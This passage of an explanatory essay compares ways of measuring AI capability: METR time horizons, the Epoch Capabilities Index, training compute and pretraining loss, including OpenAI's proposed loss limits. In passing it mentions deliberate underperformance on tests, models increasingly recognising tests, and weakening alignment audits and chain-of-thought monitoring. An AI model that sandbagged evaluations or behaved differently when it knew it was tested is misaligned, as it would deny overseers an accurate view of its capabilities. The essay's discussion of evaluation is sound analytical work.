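The move to Time Horizon 1.1 changed the trend as well as the intervals. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models were the same, and the switch to new testing software explains only a small part of the difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity.

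Seismologists also revise their magnitudes, but better data brings their estimates closer to the size of a slip that really happened. METR measures a model's performance on a chosen set of tasks and expresses the result in hours. A model has no single time horizon independent of the choice of tasks, so time horizon is not an anchored quantity, even though its unit is physical.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's figure. For GPT-5, the figures are 14.5 hours on WeirdML and 3.6 hours from METR. Part of the gap comes from how the human times were obtained. WeirdML's are estimates for a median AI researcher working without AI, whereas METR timed contractors and let them use language models on the RE-Bench tasks, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out. AI help shortens the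 human times and so lowers METR's horizons.

METR's and WeirdML's measures put the models they share in the same order, and their doubling times are similar (about five months for WeirdML). Moment magnitude matched the older scales in its numbers as well as its order, but an "hour" on METR's scale is a different unit from an "hour" on WeirdML's. Anyone who sets a capability threshold in hours would have to name the task suite and the people who were timed.

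### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the saturated chart on 20 November 2026. The full title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

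*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, which is tenfold a year, the horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to a 40-hour working week in a little over six months, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Results on the longer suite therefore seem to continue the old trend, although the 12-hour starting figure is very uncertain.

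METR needed longer tasks so that the strongest models would fail some of them. Longer tasks also make METR rely more on estimated lengths, because timing several experts on a month-long task would take several months of paid work. If METR's estimates for these tasks are as accurate as its earlier ones, a task estimated at 40 hours has an 80% chance of taking between 10 and 160 hours. The new estimates may well be less accurate, because METR could check its earlier ones only on tasks that somebody had finished.

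The open-ended tasks produced weaker results. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two judgments are hard to reconcile, but under either one the models have improved and still aren't good at the task. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

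Data from inside AI companies point to the same gap. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That corresponds to a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that projected horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply, and 41 times as long as Google's imply. Those projections are extrapolated from a composite index of benchmark scores, so Naam's comparison tests the extrapolation more than METR's own measurements.

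Part of the gap may arise because the people METR timed were new to the tasks, while an employee already knows the project. On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors. Work that counts as 30 hours on METR's scale might therefore take an employee 3, with no change in what the model can do. The rest of the gap probably reflects the work itself. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its earlier research found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

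### Whether the growth is really exponential

It is possible to accept all of METR's measurements and still doubt that capability is growing exponentially. The doubt concerns how human working time relates to difficulty. A mechanic may find a fault in ten minutes that costs an amateur a whole weekend, and few people would call the mechanic a hundred times as capable. Psychologists who time people on tests generally find that differences in ability multiply the time a problem takes. Suppose, then, that a person of ability $a$ needs a time $t$ for a task of difficulty $d$, where

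$$\log t = k(d - a)$$

and $k$ is a constant. If the difficulty a model can handle rises by the same amount each year, the logarithm of its horizon also rises by the same amount each year, and the horizon itself grows exponentially. The exponential would then come from the way METR converts difficulty into hours, and the models' progress would be steady.

METR's data fit this account. The share of tasks a model solves rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its horizon, by roughly 6 percentage points for each doubling. It would also be strange to read the hours themselves as capability. Opus 4.6 added nearly 7 hours to Opus 4.5's 5.3, so two and a half months of work would count as a bigger advance than the whole earlier history of AI.

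This doesn't prove that progress is steady, because nobody has an independent scale of difficulty to check it against. A straight line on a plot against the share of tasks solved depends on how many tasks the suite has at each length. If METR had included twice as many long tasks, the same models would have produced a different line.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested one part of the conversion. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He found it close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from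 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

By METR's estimates, models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of 60 minutes. Some of the growth in those years probably required less improvement than the chart suggests. So neither multiplying a task's length by a fixed factor nor adding a fixed number of hours raises its difficulty by a constant amount.

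One argument for taking hours at face value is that working time is what employers pay for and what an attacker with too few skilled people lacks. A model that can do a month's project unaided saves someone a month of work, however its ability is best described. Hours are also convenient for setting capability thresholds. If experts judge that a certain cyberattack needs three months of skilled work, a regulator can ask whether models can do work of that kind and length without first settling whether capability has grown exponentially or steadily.

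For that purpose, the horizon has to be measured on the right kind of task. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work, and its main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The regulator would also want a model's failure to be much more likely than 50% before relying on it, since an attacker can try more than once. METR doesn't report horizons for very high or very low success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon, for instance, would require many more tasks, nearly all free of errors.

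## The Epoch Capabilities Index: joining many benchmarks into one scale

METR needed new, longer tasks before it could measure the strongest models again. Joining existing tests is an easier way to extend a scale. An easy benchmark covers the weak models, a harder one covers the strong ones, and the scores of models tested on both show how the benchmarks' difficulties compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for doing this. Google DeepMind, where two of the five authors work, provided funding. The other three are at Epoch AI, which publishes regularly updated results as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

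### How the benchmarks are joined

The method gives each model $m$ one number for its capability, $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets two numbers, a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR fits. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability, so it saturates quickly.

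The formula comes from item response theory, which METR's method resembles. The link function is the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability of success. Item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions, but developers often publish only average scores, so Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as a single item. This lets them include many more benchmarks, but it also means that splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its weight in the results.

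Suppose every slope is 1, and a model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. On the logistic curve, the model is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. A second model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 88%. It is 2 units above the hard benchmark and therefore 5 above the easy one, where its expected score is 99.3%. The two models are 3 units apart, although the second never took the easy benchmark.

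Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so a computer adjusts them and the capabilities together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data don't fix the zero or the unit of the scale. For example, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Those models are at 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale is about 24 points on the public index.

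### What the curve does near the top

Turning the formula round gives the model's position from its score $s$:

$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The fraction $s/(1-s)$ is the odds of success. With a slope of 1, the positions are as follows.

| Score | Odds of success | Units above the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.37 to 1 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | 0.7 |
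| 88% | 7.3 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 50% to 67%, so both count as 0.7 units. The scale therefore separates models whose percentage scores are close together near 100%. Cutting the error rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 adds less than 2 percentage points to a score but 2.3 units on this scale, which is close to the 2.9 units for a cut from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20.

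The same stretching magnifies the effect of mistakes in the test. On a test of 100 questions, one error in the answer key lowers a model by 0.7 units if its score drops from 99% to 98%, but by only 0.04 if it drops from 51% to 50%. The effect of chance is less uneven because scores vary less near the top, but the standard error still grows from 0.2 units at 50% to 1.0 at 99%. A model with full marks has no definite position, since its odds are infinite.

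The fitting procedure limits the damage by comparing predicted and actual scores rather than their odds. If a model scores 99.5%, predictions of 99% and 99.9% are both very close, so that benchmark has little influence on the model's capability estimate. The estimate depends mainly on benchmarks where the model scores near the middle of the scale, so the method works well as long as every model has some benchmarks in that range.

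### The data and the checks on it

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, mostly from 2023 onwards. These scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, even after leaving out models with three or fewer scores. Ho and colleagues used them to estimate 253 parameters, which leaves only about five scores per parameter. A school examination board has far more data because thousands of pupils answer the same questions.

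The fit is nevertheless fairly good. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The estimated pace of progress hardly depended on any particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, and the median pace was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all were included. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers report results than on benchmarks those developers ignore. This difference is less than three months' progress and could easily be chance.

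The most useful check was against METR's time horizons, which played no part in the fit. Capability estimates predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. The fitted relation is

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

For GPT-5 this gives about 3 hours, close to METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every measure of AI models has risen since 2023, and any two measures that rise with release date will correlate. Still, the joined scale did better than most of the individual benchmarks in it, which benefited from the same trend.

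Some of the prediction errors form a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A single capability number can't show such differences, so Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It aligns them with the general index, so a model with 170 overall would be expected to score 170 in mathematics.

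These indices can reverse the general index's ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the cybersecurity index than from the general one.

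### Frontier scores in 2026

Epoch AI's scores of September 2026 include these:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133–138 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150 | 149–151 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 153–157 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Fable 5.1 had gained 2 points since Lee's comparison. Such shifts are normal because Epoch AI refits all the scores whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier set of Epoch AI scores but slightly behind it by September.

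The uncertainty interval for Fable 5's score is 6 points wide, equal to nearly half a year of progress at the recent pace, while GPT-5.1's is just over 2 points wide. Part of the reason is that Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150, so uncertainty grows with distance from that score. Uncertainty would also grow if fewer benchmarks could still separate the strongest models. Whatever the cause, the index cannot reliably rank models that are 1 or 2 points apart, as the leading models usually are.

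The scores are also hard to translate into what a model can do. Epoch gave six models, including two at the top of the index, realistic tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### When every benchmark is near its top

At launch, Epoch AI described the index as "saturation-proof", which is true only as long as other benchmarks can take over from those that saturate. If a model scored close to 100% on every benchmark, a very large range of capabilities would fit its results about equally well. The fitting procedure would still produce a number, but that number would depend mainly on small technical choices, such as the penalty on extreme values.

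Epoch AI says that the index, like chess ratings, has no maximum. It also says that a benchmark is poor at separating models that score near 0% or 100%, so its subject indices require a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. In practice, the general index is limited by the level at which the hardest benchmarks saturate, much as METR's measurements were limited by its longest tasks. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest benchmarks in the 2025 paper, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of it.

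Adding a harder benchmark helps only if current models can do part of it. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them fall on the flat lower end of the curve. FrontierMath Erdős would be an extreme case, since only GPT-6 Astra has solved any of its 68 conjectures. Astra solved two, and if it had solved only one, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 0.7 units higher, assuming a slope of 1. A new benchmark can be placed reliably on the scale only when several models score well above zero on it and also score below the maximum on an older benchmark.

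### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time, with the meeting point estimated from the data. In the best fit, the lines met in April 2024, and the pace of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95.

This is weak evidence by itself. In simulations with realistic data, the method usually detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, which would make it valuable as an early warning. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. The factor of 1.95 also fell just short of the 2 that the paper required for a detection.

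Epoch AI has since extended the data back to December 2021 and found that the yearly gain in scores rose from about 8 points to about 15, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more strictly by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and checking how well each predicted the following six months. It did this for the general index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics index built from answers to individual questions, and a measure from WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

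On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were gaining 14 points a year on the general index and other models 6.

### How much the link function decides

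The index can measure the pace of progress only if it is an interval scale, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. Epoch AI says it is, in the sense that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise at the same rate as the index.

But the intervals come from the link function, which is a convention. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% counts nearly 18 times as much as one from 50% to 51% under the S-curve, but the same under the line. The two versions fitted the data about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the curve), so we can't tell from the benchmark scores which is right.

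This matters little for the broad trend, because the two shapes nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the information comes from. A deeper problem remains even if everyone agrees on the S-curve. Define a new capability number $K = e^{C}$ and a new difficulty $L = e^{D}$. Then

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big) = \frac{K^{\alpha}}{K^{\alpha} + L^{\alpha}}$$

Every predicted score is the same as before, but $C$ rises by a steady 0.55 units a year while $K$ grows by 73% a year. Nobody could therefore tell from benchmark scores whether capability is growing steadily or exponentially. The index is related to METR's horizon in the same way that $C$ is related to $K$, so Epoch's straight line and METR's exponential are largely the same trend plotted on different scales.

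If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, we could change the models' capability numbers in any way that kept the models in the same order and still reproduce the scores. The method rules out these alternative scales by assuming that all the curves have the same shape, shifted and stretched for each benchmark. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and software repairs should all follow that shape, and there are too few scores to check whether they do.

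The objection weakens the evidence that progress has been faster since 2024. In Epoch's September data, the best non-reasoning models score from 126 to 138 points and the best reasoning models from 137 to 162, so the two groups barely overlap. If a point above 137 stood for less capability than a point lower down, the same change of pace would appear without any real acceleration.

The jump is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the size of the scale's intervals. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, it scored higher than every earlier model, and no non-reasoning model passed it until GPT-4.5 five months later. So reasoning models clearly brought a sudden advance on these benchmarks, but whether they also brought a lasting increase in the pace of progress depends on the scale.

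### Benchmarks built around current models

The scale might plausibly stretch at that point because the tests change along with the models. People write new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. More than half of the benchmarks in the 2025 paper (22) came out in or after April 2024, when the pace appears to change. Many of the older tests were about common sense or recall, such as trivia questions. The newer ones lean towards programming, mathematics and tasks with many steps, which developers trained reasoning models to do. Adding such tests tilts the index towards the new models' strengths.

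In principle, the slopes correct for some tests separating models more sharply than others. A rise from 27% to 88% counts as 3 units on a test with a slope of 1, but only 1.5 units on a test with a slope of 2. In the published index, the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. But the fitting procedure penalises extreme slopes, and without the penalty they are about twice as steep. If the true slopes are steeper than the fitted ones, the index overstates recent progress. The correction also assumes that all benchmarks follow the same type of curve.

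Epoch's other measures partly address this concern. The mathematics index covers a single subject, so a shift from trivia to reasoning cannot explain its acceleration, though most of its questions also come from recent, harder tests. METR uses the same suite for every model, but that suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up when models reached them. METR's results and the index may therefore agree partly because both are distorted in the same way.

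WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its scores required no joining, and they showed no acceleration, as a critic would predict. Epoch AI instead attributes this to WeirdML giving models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change.

A promising test would be to refit the index using only benchmarks with similar slopes, or with less weight on the maths and coding tests, and see whether the acceleration remains. Using only benchmarks from before 2024 is a more obvious test but a less promising one, because the strongest models have saturated most of those benchmarks and the refitted index would not distinguish well between them.

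Epoch AI cautions that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. The acceleration there is probably real, but its size is uncertain and it may not extend to other kinds of work. If the abilities that make a model dangerous depend on long chains of reasoning, an index that leans towards reasoning may be a better guide to that danger than one that doesn't.

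### The comparison with earthquake scales

If seismologists had simply joined their older scales by overlap, the combined scale would still have saturated at about 8.5, because a joined scale reaches no higher than the highest-reaching scale in it.

The Epoch index is at that stage and has no underlying quantity comparable to seismic moment. Epoch infers both the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models from the same set of model scores.

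The joined earthquake scales also rested on more stable measurements. A seismograph built in 1930 responds to a new earthquake in the same way as to an old one, while benchmark makers redesign their tests each year to tell the latest models apart. METR's time horizon is the outside check that comes closest to what a survey of the fault provides for earthquakes, but it is also a record of tasks solved.

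## Perplexity and training compute: measures taken from how a model is made

METR and Epoch AI both base their measures on tasks that models solve or fail. Two other measures, training compute and pretraining loss, come from how a model is made. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train the model, and pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text before later training. These are AI's closest candidates for an equivalent of seismic moment, which depends on how much rock slipped and how far. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether developers should use loss to decide when to hold back.

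Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. A measure of training compute can include both stages, but pretraining loss measures only the result of the first.

### Counting the operations

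Developers estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text. For each token, a model uses each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is therefore

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the estimate counts only the parameters used. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, since it takes computation both to generate the model's attempts and to train on them.

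Compute suits legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It also has no maximum, and deliberate underperformance on tests doesn't lower it. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the model's society-wide risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold for the same duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times as high, $10^{26}$, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

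On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, some of them far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) states that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. The disclosure therefore shows that a model can advance the frontier from below the state thresholds, but not that Anthropic's strongest model is below them.

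### Why compute and capability drift apart

McCandlish credits much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. If each year's improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, a model equal to one that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take less than $10^{25}$ in a little over two years. Models just below a fixed compute threshold would therefore be more capable every year. Seismologists don't have this problem, because the rigidity of rock is the same for an earthquake in 1857 as for one in 2011.

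Later training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one used for pretraining, depending on the quality of the tasks and grading. Reasoning models also do part of their work when someone uses them, which a count of training operations leaves out.

Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$ operations. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. On the assumption above, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of better algorithms. A low threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, if regulators then test those models and don't treat the number of operations as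 a measure of danger.

Proposals for international agreements often depend on monitoring the large computing clusters that frontier training needs. backslashN worries that these plans will fail if a dangerous model can be trained on a cluster too small to monitor. But developers need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even when no single training run is very large. A limit on a company's total compute might therefore slow it down even if a limit on each run would not.

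### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss measures the result of pretraining, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages them:

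$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token at position $i$, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. If a model gave 50%, 25% and 80% to three successive tokens, the negative natural logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average is 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. People in this debate often say "perplexity" when they quote figures for $L$, which they also call log-perplexity.

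The test text must be new to the model, because a model that has memorised a text predicts it almost perfectly. OpenAI uses code from its private monorepo, a single repository for all of a company's code. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff calling this their best held-out test and joking that a model "is its monorepo loss".

Loss per token also depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to 90. If the passage has 100 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If another developer's software divides the same passage into 130 tokens and its model predicts the passage equally well, the loss is 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit per token would affect Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this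 is not hard. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the difference, as long as both developers used the same text.

A low loss doesn't always mean more correct answers, because the measure combines accuracy with confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple case with two possible answers. A model is right with frequency $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$, so its loss is

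$$L = -a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and is 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time but is 99% confident has a higher loss, 0.70, despite being more accurate, because it is just as confident when it is wrong.

Averaging can also hide a serious error. Veličković and colleagues proved that if a transformer of a common type copies some very long string with near certainty, it must copy another string wrongly with a loss close to zero. For example, it may copy a long row of zeros correctly but miss a 1 at the end. One mistake among thousands of tokens hardly changes the average, even though it can ruin a long piece of work. This is a bigger problem for comparing models on particular long tasks than for comparing their overall predictive skill on varied text.

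### Scaling laws and the floor

Loss became important to developers because it falls predictably as they add compute. A simple scaling law has the form

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-b}$$

where $k$ and $b$ are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. The second term shrinks towards zero as compute grows. The first term, $E$, remains however large the model is, and researchers call it the irreducible loss.

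The floor exists because nobody can know exactly what a person will write next. If $p$ is the true distribution of text and $q$ the model's predictions, then

$$L = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities, and it can't go below zero. So loss can't fall below $H(p)$, just as a percentage score can't rise above 100%.

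Suppose, for illustration, that the loss floor is 0.70. A model with a loss of 0.80 then has 0.10 of reducible loss. If the next model reaches 0.75, it removes half of that reducible loss, but perplexity falls only from 2.23 to 2.12, or 5%. The improvement would look small if judged by perplexity alone.

The size of the step depends on a floor that nobody has measured. The same fall would remove a quarter of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.60, and five sixths if it were 0.74. Researchers estimate the floor by extending a curve beyond the models they have trained. In 2022, DeepMind's researchers estimated it at 1.69 for their own text, and a later refit of the same data gave 1.82. In the DeepMind fit, halving the reducible loss took about 90 times as much compute.

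One could build a scale without a maximum by counting each halving of $L - E$ as one step. Like moment magnitude, it would be based on the logarithm of what looks like a physical quantity. But an error in $E$ would distort the scale most for the strongest models, whose loss is closest to $E$. Seismic moment doesn't have this problem because it is zero when a fault hasn't slipped.

### OpenAI's proposal

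On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss figures and asked other developers to adopt the measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a model that gives a token probability $q$ can store it in about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a better predictor needs fewer bits for the same text.

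OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, plus an internal model it had not released. METR fitted two connected lines to the 13. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and the internal model has a loss of 0.732.

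*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as abilities that appeared as the loss fell. OpenAI's ratings of cyber capability also rose during the steep part of the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out "High" cyber capability. GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical" seven months later. Reinforcement learning improved in the same months, so the timing doesn't show how much of the added capability came from pretraining.

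Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the pace before February. If Pachocki is right that models will reach that range, the real floor must also be lower than the 0.70 in the example above.

He proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit to not crossing a limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a person or another model read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Because developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, they could stop before that riskier stage of training.

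Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that current tests may not cover them. He also expects the usual methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse as loss falls, and models to recognise tests more often. Neither the proposal nor a follow-up a week later by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set an initial limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

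Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. This makes it hard to set a safety limit, because a regulator needs to know at what loss a model could help make a biological weapon, and a smooth curve doesn't show that. Du (2024) similarly found, in tests of knowledge and reasoning, that some abilities can't be extrapolated from the performance of models with higher loss.

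Moment magnitude doesn't forecast every consequence of an earthquake either, but seismologists can use records of many past earthquakes to relate moment to tsunamis. AI evaluators have no comparable records for the capabilities that matter most, which are by definition ones that no earlier model had. A loss limit could still make sense as a rule for stopping when developers don't know what further training will produce, but it wouldn't help them work out which dangers to look for.

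### Whether the curve has the right shape

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, partly because the test text is code. Developers have recently put more emphasis on code, so their models may have become better at predicting it without improving as much elsewhere. Raschka, who takes the curve as evidence that pretraining is still improving, also thinks some gains may come from choices such as how much code to train on.

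A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may also affect the early part of the curve. GPT-4o's system has a larger vocabulary than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used and tends to cut a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss looks too high next to GPT-4's, and some of the flat stretch is an artifact of the change. The change wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came well after it.

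The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts Ord's suspicion but adds that OpenAI admits the held-out data is small. A seven-fold change in pace is also a lot to infer from 13 models, only a few of which came out after February 2026. Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 too, which gives some outside support for the direction of the change, but the exact factor is much less certain.

### What reinforcement learning adds

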